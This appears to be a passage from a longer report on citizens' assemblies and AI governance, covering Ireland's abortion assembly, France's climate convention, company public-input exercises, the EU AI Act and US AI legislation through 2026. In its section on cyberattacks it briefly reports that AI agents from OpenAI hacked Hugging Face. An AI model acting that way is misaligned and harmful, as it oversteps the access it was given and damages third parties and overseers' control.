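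Using these systems to discuss AI itself also creates a conflict of interest. Google DeepMind researchers helped produce both systems, and Google sells AI models that a public forum might want to restrict. Nothing in the results suggests that this conflict affected them. A government could reduce the risk by running the same discussion with models from several companies, including open models that outsiders can examine, and comparing the outcomes.

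### Binding decisions, organised opponents and real losses

None of the AI experiments produced a decision that anyone had to obey. Making the decisions binding might change the discussion. People might take more care if their budget became law, or they might bargain harder and conceal what they would accept. The finding that stubborn agents gain influence suggests that some people would try bargaining harder. If the budget were worth billions, companies and campaign groups would hire experts to write the agents' instructions.

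Participants also faced no organised opponent. An online session of an hour or so gives lobbyists no time to act, but an assembly of average length would give them most of a year to buy advertisements, court its members and attack its organisers. The car industry defeated the speed governors in Cincinnati in less time than that. Researchers could study this pressure on a small scale by giving a panel real money to allocate and inviting interest groups to campaign before it votes.

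Real losses would be harder to reproduce. A participant who moved 15 per cent of an imaginary budget from one priority to another lost no money. The West Coast longshoremen, by contrast, were bargaining over their own jobs and pensions. A panel on AI in translation would need to include translators in their fifties, who may understand the arguments for cheaper translation but have no other way to pay a mortgage.

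## What governments and companies did with the advice of citizens' assemblies

Micah Weinberg of the Carnegie Endowment writes in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (2026) that the official response to citizens' advice is often "opaque or absent". But the OECD report that measured the length of citizens' assemblies found that authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations in about three-quarters of the 55 exercises for which it had data. This may overstate how often authorities follow the advice, because the OECD had found nearly 300 exercises in all and organisers are more likely to keep records of a success.

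Officials also choose which recommendations to carry out. In *Cherry-picking participation* (2018), Joan Font, Graham Smith and colleagues traced 571 proposals from public participation in Spanish towns. Officials were more likely to carry out a proposal if it cost little, left existing policy unchanged and had support inside the town government. A high adoption rate may therefore mean only that citizens asked for what officials already wanted. Tracing a few recommendations from the assembly to the law shows more about citizens' influence than counting how many were adopted.

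### Ireland's assembly on abortion

From 1983, the Eighth Amendment to Ireland's constitution protected the right to life of the unborn, which ruled out almost all abortions. Only a referendum could change it. In July 2016 both houses of parliament voted to set up a citizens' assembly to consider the amendment and four other subjects. According to Carnegie UK's *Citizens' Assembly of Ireland* (2026), the assembly had 99 randomly chosen members and a chairperson, and it spent five of its twelve weekends on abortion. Members questioned doctors, lawyers, campaigners and people with personal experience.

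In April 2017 the members voted to replace the clause with one that let parliament make laws on abortion. Sixty-four per cent also wanted abortion to be available whatever the woman's reasons, at least early in pregnancy, which went further than many politicians had expected. A parliamentary committee spent months on the report and agreed that the clause should go, but wanted nothing in its place. The government's bill nevertheless followed the assembly's version, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *The Irish abortion referendum*. Voters approved it on 25 May 2018 by 66.4 per cent to 33.6, the Council of Europe reports. That December parliament legalised abortion on request up to 12 weeks.

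Ireland might have held a referendum anyway. Pressure had grown since 2012, when Savita Halappanavar died of sepsis after a hospital refused her an abortion during a miscarriage, and polls already showed majority support for some reform. The assembly probably had more influence on the terms of the reform. Much of the earlier debate had been about narrow exceptions, such as pregnancy after rape, and the members' vote made it easier for politicians to propose a broader law.

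Irish voters have accepted some of these bodies' recommendations and rejected others. An earlier convention of citizens and politicians had recommended same-sex marriage and a lower minimum age for presidential candidates. In May 2015, 62 per cent voted for same-sex marriage, but 73 per cent voted against letting 21-year-olds run for president. The 2016 assembly's work on fixed-term parliaments and the conduct of referendums also led to little change, though the same members had handled these topics in much the same way as their others.

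### France's climate convention

President Emmanuel Macron announced the Citizens' Convention for Climate in April 2019, after months of "yellow vest" protests that had begun over fuel taxes. Its 150 members, chosen by lot, had to find ways to cut French greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". They met for seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020 and made 149 proposals. Macron had promised to send the most fully developed ones "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or straight into regulations, as the French think tank Terra Nova (2020) records.

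The president then rejected three proposals, including a tax on dividends and a lower motorway speed limit. A junior minister, Brune Poirson, told the Assemblée nationale that he had taken up all the others in full, and an opposition member shouted that this was false. Later counts of the proposals taken up in full were much lower.

| Who counted | Adopted as proposed | Adopted in a modified form | Rejected |
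|---|---|---|---|
| Poirson | All but three | | Three |
| Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate* | 10 per cent | 37 per cent | 53 per cent |
| Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* | 20 per cent | 51 per cent | The remaining 29 per cent |

The counts differ partly because they were made at different times. Dimitri Courant, a political scientist who observed the convention, counted government orders and the climate bill as ministers proposed it, while Averchenkova and colleagues could include four more years of policy. The activists Bourdeaud and Ollivier, in *What to learn from three French Citizens’ Assemblies*, counted only 15 proposals that had really taken effect, about a tenth of the total.

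The counts also depend on what "modified" means. The convention wanted to ban domestic flights where a train could make the journey in under four hours. Parliament set the limit at two and a half hours, which stopped flights on only three routes. The convention also wanted to ban advertising that people have not chosen to see. The government instead planned to make companies switch off illuminated advertisements between 1 a.m. and 6 a.m., and a table on the site of the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat (2021) lists the proposal on billboards as partly implemented. Counting such changes as success raises the share of proposals France had adopted by 2025 from 20 to 71 per cent.

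When the members met for the last time in early 2021, they gave the government an average mark of 3.7 out of 10 for its response and 2.5 for whether that response would meet the emissions target, Modern Ghana reports. Macron later dropped the one referendum he had planned, on adding environmental protection to the constitution.

Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government preferred incentives to regulation and responded better to detailed proposals. They also found that several proposals had not been part of established political debate before the convention, so its members did more than repeat ministers' existing plans.

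### Britain's debate on genetically modified crops

In the summer of 2003 the British government paid for *GM Nation?*, a public debate on whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. An independent board ran it, and anyone could take part, so it was not a citizens' assembly. According to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, people held between 400 and 700 meetings and returned about 37,000 feedback forms. The organisers also recruited ten small discussion groups of people who had not been involved in the issue.

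Just over half of those who joined the open debate wanted no GM crops in Britain under any circumstances. The recruited groups preferred delay to a permanent ban, but grew more worried about the risks as they learned about them over two weeks. A separate survey for the official evaluators found that only 36 per cent of the public opposed GM food (FoodNavigator, *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report*, 2004). The open meetings had therefore probably exaggerated public hostility, the error that random selection is meant to prevent.

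The British government had promised to take the findings of the debate on GM crops into account, but had not said how. In March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, announced that Britain would oppose GM beet and oilseed rape but accept one type of GM maize, subject to conditions. She based the choice between crops on large field trials of their effects on wildlife (Hansard, 2004). Most of the trial results came out after the debate had ended. When an opposition MP asked what the debate had been for, she replied that nobody had intended it as a referendum.

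Three weeks later Bayer, the only company with permission to grow the maize, abandoned it. Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004) reports that the company blamed the delay and uncertainty the government's conditions would cause. People who had opposed early commercial planting got what they wanted, but it is hard to say how much the debate contributed. Beckett mentioned the public's wish for strong regulation when she defended her rules. But supermarkets had been avoiding GM ingredients for years, which gave Bayer little reason to wait.

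### Belgium's panel on AI

Belgium organised a citizens' panel on AI during its presidency of the Council of the European Union in early 2024. Sixty Belgians, selected by lot, met for three weekends between February and April. The organisers asked them for a general "vision" of AI in Europe instead of specific recommendations. The panel produced nine messages, including that AI should help people at work without replacing them. It also called for more investment in AI and attention to its environmental effects.

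The EU institutions had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, more than two months before the panel first met, so the panel could influence only later policy. *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, an account by Missions Publiques, the consultancy that ran the panel, reports that members wanted stricter rules than the Act's on deepfakes and on human control of decisions. When they presented their conclusions in May, the prime minister said these "can feed into" European policies. The Belgian EU presidency's *Citizen's panel on AI issues* quotes much praise from officials but no commitment to a particular measure.

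### Taiwan's assembly on online fraud

By early 2024, criminals in Taiwan were using AI to make advertisements in which celebrities seemed to recommend fake investments. In March the digital ministry, then led by Audrey Tang, texted 200,000 randomly selected phone numbers and chose 447 volunteers who together resembled the population. They spent a day in online groups of about ten, moderated by software, discussing what large platforms should do about false and fraudulent material. They broadly supported making platforms verify who was paying for an advertisement and holding the platforms responsible for losses.

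Parliament passed a fraud prevention law with both features in July 2024. Large platforms must check advertisers' identities and remove scam advertisements soon after officials notify them, and can be liable for victims' losses if they fail to. In May 2025 the ministry fined Meta for advertisements that did not disclose who had paid for them. Tang has said that advertisements impersonating celebrities fell by more than 90 per cent.

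Taiwan would probably have passed some law against fraud anyway, because officials had been working on the problem for some time and few voters sympathise with fraudsters. The assembly gave ministers evidence of public support for rules that the platforms disliked. The ministry's 2023 workshops on the future of AI covered much broader questions, and no law followed from them as directly.

### Public input at AI companies

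In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution", a list of principles that Anthropic uses to train its models. Participants contributed 1,127 statements online and cast more than 38,000 votes on one another's statements. They did not meet one another or question experts, so the exercise was closer to a survey than to a citizens' assembly.

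About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. The company trained one small model on each version. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in tests and performed about as well as the other in mathematics and language. Anthropic kept this model as a research experiment. In March 2024, however, the company added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

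OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test ways of collecting "democratic inputs" on how AI should behave. The teams built prototypes, but OpenAI did not commit to following any of the results. In 2025 it surveyed more than 1,000 people in many countries and compared their answers with its published rules for its models. OpenAI chose which disagreements to act on and changed some of the rules.

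Meta held larger forums. Before its 2023 forum on chatbots, it had brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. Meta said it would consider the results, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether any feature of its products came from them.

DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* summarises a talk by Claudia Chwalisz, who heads the organisation and promotes citizens' assemblies. She called the companies' experiments useful but pointed out that the companies choose the questions and need not follow the answers. Some experiments also excluded people who knew little about AI. The changes at Anthropic and OpenAI support her view, because members of the public influenced how a model should talk to them, but no company asked them whether it should build the next model.

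### The Citizens' Track at the United Nations

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that an experiment was taking place on societies "without a plan, and without consent", as UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* reports.

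A coalition of civil society groups and universities launched the Citizens' Track on AI at the same time. According to Davies in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, the coalition wants to connect local assemblies around the world with international negotiations. It asks the leaders of those negotiations to create "docking points", where they would have to hear and consider the assemblies' conclusions.

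In September the Citizens' Track on AI was still holding workshops to design a toolkit for the local assemblies, so there were no recommendations to follow yet. The next Dialogue is in New York in May 2027. The main product of the 2026 Dialogue was a summary by its co-chairs, so even if citizens had a good formal way to contribute, they would still have to persuade national governments.

### Conditions for follow-through

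| Exercise | Promise beforehand | Public vote | Question | Timing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, abortion | Parliament would consider the report | Yes | One clause of the constitution | Before parliament had settled on a proposal | New clause and new law |
| France, climate | Best proposals would go forward "without filter" | No | Most of the economy | Before the climate bill | A fifth adopted, half modified |
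| Britain, GM crops | Ministers would take account of it | No | One technology | Before most trial results | One crop approved, never grown |
| Belgium, AI | Officials would pass on the conclusions | No | AI in general | After the AI Act deal | No specific measure announced |
| Taiwan, fraud | The ministry would use the results | No | Harmful content on large platforms | Four months before the law | Law with similar rules |
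| Anthropic, constitution | None | No | Principles for a model | During development | One principle added |

A promise to act seems to matter less than a procedure that makes someone act. Macron made the boldest promise in the table and could break it because he alone decided what "without filter" meant. Irish politicians promised only to consider the assembly's report, but parliament assigned a committee to respond, the committee had to publish its reasons, and voters then had to decide on any constitutional change.

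*Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (Petit and Oleart, 2026) discusses the political theorist Cristina Lafont's objection that assemblies ask everyone else to defer blindly to a few people chosen by lot. Linking an assembly to a referendum has the further benefit of answering much of this objection, because the other citizens decide. Courant thinks France should have committed from the start to a referendum on the whole report, and cites studies suggesting that voters would have approved almost all of it. But voters might still have rejected proposals that looked popular beforehand, as they did with speed governors in Cincinnati.

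The government of the Canadian province of British Columbia asked a citizens' assembly a narrow question, how the province should elect its legislature, and promised to put any proposed change to voters. In 2004 the assembly of 160 citizens recommended a new electoral system, and the government held the referendum the following year. Almost 58 per cent voted in favour, but the government had set the threshold at 60 per cent, so the old system stayed.

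When an assembly answers a narrow question, it is easier to see whether the government is evading its advice. Everyone in Ireland could tell whether the government had proposed to replace the Eighth Amendment, whereas people still disagree about what France did with 149 proposals. France's broad agenda also weakened the deliberation. Courant reports that members worked in five groups of 30, so most of them voted on measures they had not examined. Each measure also had its own opponents, such as airlines and advertisers. In Ireland, campaigners against abortion were well organised, but no industry stood to lose money from the change.

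Advice from a citizens' assembly is well timed if it arrives when officials face a decision they have not yet made. Taiwan's assembly achieved this, partly because it took only one day, but the Belgian panel did not achieve it for the AI Act.

These comparisons cannot prove that the conditions make assemblies influential. Governments may offer a vote, a clear question and good timing when they already intend to act, and a vague forum when they do not. Taiwan's ministry, for example, would have had little reason to ask about scam advertisements if it had not wanted to regulate them.

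### Cover for decisions already made

Perle Petit and Alvaro Oleart, who observed the Belgian panel throughout, see a more basic problem than weak follow-up. They accuse the organisers of "citizenwashing", or using a public exercise to make existing policy look democratic. Most of the experts who spoke came from universities, consulting and business, and none came from trade unions or digital rights groups. When participants were more critical of AI than expected, the organisers changed the speakers for the last weekend to "re-balance" the discussion. The final visions emphasised investment and competitiveness, much as EU policy did.

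They make a similar case against a 2023 European Commission panel on virtual worlds. The Commission asked 150 citizens how to develop "desirable and fair" virtual worlds, which left no room to question whether Europe should invest in them. Organisers showed participants a promotional video from the carmaker Renault without a critical response. Only one of the panel's 23 recommendations mentioned binding legislation. In a later policy paper, the Commission cited the panel where its recommendations supported the paper's arguments. *From Efficiency to Deliberation* (Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues, 2026) uses Courant's term "tamed consultation" for exercises that give symbolic support to decisions already made.

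The criticism of how the organisers framed the panels is persuasive, but the panels' agreement with official policy does not show that the organisers manipulated anyone. Many Europeans may want both investment in AI and protection from it. The Belgian members also departed from policy on deepfakes and human control, even after the change of speakers, and those conclusions would have been of little use to organisers who wanted only approval.

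Defenders of assemblies can add that even a tame one creates a public record that critics can use. The low marks French members gave the government embarrassed it because everyone could compare its bill with their proposals. Averchenkova and colleagues found that the convention put new ideas on the political agenda, which fits Kingdon's theory of policy windows.

That reply works only if citizens recommend something specific enough to compare with what officials do next. A Belgian minister could adopt almost any AI policy and describe it as serving people. A recommendation that, say, every deepfake advertisement carry a label by 2026 would have been harder to ignore, because journalists could have checked whether officials followed it.

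Politicians may also need political cover to make a decision they have been avoiding. Opponents accused the Irish government of using the assembly to postpone a politically risky vote, and they may have been right about its motives. But the members gave a clear public answer, which made further delay difficult. A government that fears both the AI industry and the voters might use an assembly in a similar way, provided the law can still be changed when the members report.

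## The record of AI policy from 2021 to 2026

The Belgian panel on AI met too late to influence the EU's AI Act, but legislators had already been debating the law for almost three years. American states, school districts and UN diplomats have also had to make decisions about AI. These decisions are the most direct evidence of whether democracies can decide how AI will be used before it arrives.

The table applies the four tests to ten cases. All ten made the news, often because something had gone wrong, so the table probably leaves out cases in which an early, little-noticed decision prevented a problem.

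| Matter | Main effects foreseen? | Public choice before lock-in? | Binding on builders? | Changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on high-risk uses | Largely | Yes | From December 2027 | Too early to tell |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | By a few people in 2021 | Partly, after ChatGPT but before most firms had reorganised around AI | Yes, with fines possible since August 2026 | Too early to tell |
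| Sexual deepfake apps | Yes | No | Yes, in the EU since December 2026 | Little so far |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | Yes | No | Hardly | No |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes | No, only talks | No | No |
| AI in American schools | Partly | No | No, the bans bind schools | Too early to tell |
| Companion chatbots and minors | Partly | Only in Italy | In some places | Partly, after deaths and lawsuits |
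| Fall in US computer science enrolment | Hardly | No | No | No |
| US state laws on frontier AI | Partly | Partly | Yes, mainly duties to disclose | Too early to tell |
| US data centres | Electricity use, yes | Yes, place by place | Yes, locally | Perhaps where companies build |

### Europe's early law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal regulated AI according to how it was used. A company that sold software for ranking job applicants would have to test it, keep records and let a person supervise it, while the maker of a spam filter would have no such duties. Legislators therefore debated AI in hiring, education, policing and asylum before most employers and governments relied on it.

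The proposal for the EU AI Act left out general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Lee and Chaudhry, in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models*, call it "conspicuously devoid" of references to them. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, write that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators, which would mean the proposal was out of date before it became law.

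Uuk (2026) disagrees in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. The Future of Life Institute, where Uuk works, and other groups pointed out the gap in August 2021. The Slovenian government raised it that November while chairing the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, and the French government took it further in 2022. Uuk helped to shape these rules and has a reason to defend them, but the dates support the argument. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* shows that ministers agreed their position on 6 December 2022. It already included some duties for general-purpose systems, which ministers can't have written in response to ChatGPT because it had appeared only six days earlier. The European Parliament added stricter duties for the most capable models in June 2023, when ChatGPT was already widely known.

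The law entered into force in August 2024, but its duties began in stages. In 2026 the EU postponed some of them.

| Duty | Start | Months after the 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 | 45 |
| Documentation, copyright and safety duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | 51 |
| Fines for breaking those duties | August 2026 | 63 |
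| Chatbots must say that they are AI | August 2026 | 63 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and asylum decisions | December 2027, originally August 2026 | 79, originally 63 |
| High-risk AI in products, such as lifts and toys | August 2028, originally August 2027 | 87, originally 75 |

The law firm CMS attributes the postponement to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Standards set out how a company can show that it complies, for example how to test hiring software for bias. Without them, firms would have had little idea how to fulfil their legal duties. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) gives the same reason. But the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* also presents the amendment as a step towards a more competitive Europe, so officials had economic motives too.

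The EU thus postponed the high-risk rules, which its legislators had foreseen best, while the rules for general-purpose models, which it added last, began on time. The later rules were easier to put into practice because they apply to few companies and a single EU office with more than 125 staff enforces them. The high-risk rules need working authorities in 27 countries. For general-purpose models, the office had nearly a thousand participants help write a voluntary code instead of waiting for formal standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

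The AI Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force, while the amendment postponing its high-risk duties took eight. The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. That was six days before the high-risk duties would have begun. A narrow question and a fixed deadline seem to have helped, as they did in some of the citizens' assemblies.

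### The ban on sexual deepfake apps

The same amendment bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The danger had been known since at least 2019, when an app called DeepNude, which removed women's clothes from photographs, caused an outcry. Yet the 2021 proposal required only that people label deepfakes. Early in 2026, users of the social network X began using its Grok chatbot to undress people in photographs, and Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) describes the outrage that followed. Legislators were already considering an AI bill, so they added a ban to it, which fits Kingdon's idea of a policy window.

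The EU's ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes took effect on 2 December 2026, about 11 months after the Grok scandal but more than seven years after DeepNude. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A day later, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU.

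One day is too soon to judge a law. The ban may also work better against some targets than others. According to The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images*, a company may keep selling an image generator if it has adequate safeguards against such images. X has staff, advertisers and European revenue to lose if Grok lacks these safeguards. The anonymous owner of a small website outside Europe has much less to lose, which may be why the Commission also questioned Google, Apple and Meta about how people find these apps.

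### Warnings about cyberattacks and weapons

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) predicted that AI would make cyberattacks cheaper and more frequent. In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks within two years. In November 2026 the centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

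Governments had settled little by then. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call reported. That summer, AI agents from OpenAI hacked the technology company Hugging Face. A mandatory review might have prevented an incident like this, but it would have done less to stop the attacks that autumn. Many of the attackers used cheap open models or bought stolen access to other models, and a rule for new frontier models does not cover copies that people have already downloaded.

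The British centre also said that ordinary good security practice would stop nearly all the attacks it had seen. Governments may therefore have missed routine measures that required no knowledge of the next AI model, such as making hospitals and software firms fix known flaws within days.

Diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack, after a UN arms conference put the subject on its agenda in 2013. The conference works by consensus, so one country can block a treaty. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for more talks, but its resolutions are not binding. Meanwhile, both sides in the Ukraine war were using drones that could follow a target without a pilot's help.

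The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that governments agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write them, and governments have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes plans for a U.S. autonomous warfare command that would begin operating by October 2027, about a year before the experts are due to finish.

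Dafoe's account explains this delay better than ignorance or the slowness of parliaments does, since thirteen years was enough time to understand the issue. Countries that expect to fight with these weapons have been the least willing to give them up, and most of the 166 governments that wanted more talks were not close to building many of them.

### Schools, companion chatbots and students

In September 2026 America's two largest school districts, New York and Los Angeles, announced bans on pupils' use of generative AI. New York's covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all pupils, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). Both districts had reversed their AI policies before. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, launched its own chatbot for pupils in 2024 and withdrew it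 within months, after the company that built it ran into financial trouble. New York blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 and lifted the restriction that May.

Pupils who began eighth grade under the new ban were in fourth grade when ChatGPT appeared, so many had used AI for years. The districts can't stop them from using chatbots at home. But a district can lift a ban as easily as it imposed it, and Collingridge favoured steps that are easy to correct. It is also hard to blame school boards for having had no plan, because they had little solid evidence to base one on. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026) reports on a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, of which only 52 could test cause and effect.

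Companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, reached teenagers with even less discussion. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had noticed in the 1960s that people confided in ELIZA, a very simple chat program, so the attraction was foreseeable, though its strength was much harder to predict. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. In November 2025, the company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind children that they are talking to a machine.

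Congress was slower. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on harm to children online, some covering chatbots. Senators were still introducing new bills in June 2026, according to *Curtis, Schiff Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children from AI Chatbot Risks*, from the Office of Sen. John Curtis.

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because of the risks to minors. The authority used a general privacy law that legislators had written without companion chatbots in mind. Frances Kelsey had likewise used an existing drug law to keep thalidomide off the American market.

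Undergraduate enrolment in computer science in the United States fell by more than 12 per cent in autumn 2026, and by 18 per cent over two years, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Nobody had decided how many Americans should study the subject. The headline attributes the fall to AI, which is plausible because AI now writes so much code and companies have cut entry-level jobs. But technology firms had also hired too many people during the pandemic and then dismissed some of them, which may also have discouraged students. Graduate enrolment fell by 27 per cent over the two years, and visa policy may explain part of that, since many graduate students come from abroad.

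Whatever the cause, the fall is a good example of drift. An 18-year-old who chooses nursing over programming is making a sensible decision about one career, but many such decisions could leave too few people able to check AI's code in 2035, without any of those 18-year-olds having chosen that outcome.

### American states and attempts to override them

The United States has no broad federal AI law, so states have made most of the binding rules. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2025) listed more than 160 state AI laws by December 2025. On frontier AI, California has since January 2026 required large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents, a New York law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 (Tam, *United States*).

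By design, these laws mostly make companies disclose what they are doing. Amodei, whose company supported several of them, describes transparency as a way to collect evidence for more precise laws later. Disclosure is a small burden if the danger turns out to be small, but it leaves companies in charge of most decisions about their models.

Some states that went further have retreated. *Artificial Intelligence legislative efforts increase across the US* (Djuric, 2026) reports that Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk uses in 2024, postponed it in 2025 and revised key provisions in 2026. The EU's high-risk rules followed much the same course.

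State laws also faced a threat from Washington. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an order under which the federal government would challenge state laws in court. Transformer's *The White House's risky war on the Utah AI bill* describes the administration's first intervention after the order, against a fairly mild Utah bill by a Republican, Doug Fiefia, that would have required large developers to publish safety and child protection plans. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state senate after a letter from the White House. Four months later Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a primary, by 69.5 per cent to 30.5.

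In June 2026 two members of the US House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a 269-page draft law. For three years, it would have overridden state laws on how companies develop AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Supporters of a national standard have a reasonable argument, because a developer cannot easily train one model under fifty different sets of rules. But 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the override, and unions and consumer groups also objected.

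The sponsors had asked for comments, and in July they responded with a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, which overrode state laws in only three areas. Trahan's revised version of November would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. This looks like prior deliberation among representatives, with published reasons, organised objections and a changed text. But Trahan made the last change after an election that greatly strengthened the Democrats, so the arguments may not fully explain it.

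### The September accord

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, and the heads of several rival companies agreed. Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", while House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The House had one working week left before it broke for the elections.

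Later that month Trump and the leaders of the main AI companies signed an accord. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and focused on measures such as internal and external safety auditors. In December a White House task force gave the companies until the end of the month to hire the external auditors.

The accord was reached quickly, and if the auditors publish honest findings, it may do some good well before any statute could. But Congress did not vote on it, and a company that breaks it faces no fine. The public's only part in the decision was electing the president two years earlier.

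### Data centres and the November elections

Americans have had far more direct influence over data centres, which usually need local permission. In November 2026 voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Amodei thinks that hostility to data centres largely expresses wider economic worries about AI. He has an interest in saying so, since his company needs data centres, and residents also have plain reasons to object, such as higher electricity bills and noise. But if he is even partly right, people are using the one vote they have, on whether a data centre gets built, to express worries about AI's economic effects, and refusing a data centre gives a county no influence over what the models do.

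Democrats also won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to act on AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes the result as a warning to politicians who side with the industry. Elon Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly every statewide race. Most Republicans backed by the AI industry's campaign groups lost, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

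The newsletter Transformer concluded instead, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. There is a good case for this reading, since the president's party usually loses seats in midterms and Republicans lost in places where nobody was arguing about AI. The industry's money went mostly to Republicans, so it was bound to look wasted in such a year. Voters who told exit polls that AI was a major factor may also have named inflation and health care.

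Primaries are better evidence because they compare candidates of the same party, but their results are mixed. Fiefia won in Utah, while Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's frontier AI law, lost a House primary after the industry spent heavily against him. Researchers could learn more by checking whether Democrats gained extra votes in districts with a data centre dispute.

On either reading, the election made legislation more likely but didn't settle what the laws should contain. Afterwards, the Democratic analyst David Shor said, "We're watching the birth of a new political issue" (Associated Press, *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda*, 2026).

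### Three bills in December

By 4 December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies get approval before they release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies and hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would also let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow, making it the first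 of these bills to deal directly with pacing.

The debate over whether the government should have the power to block a model moved far in six months. When Amodei proposed this power in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to stop.

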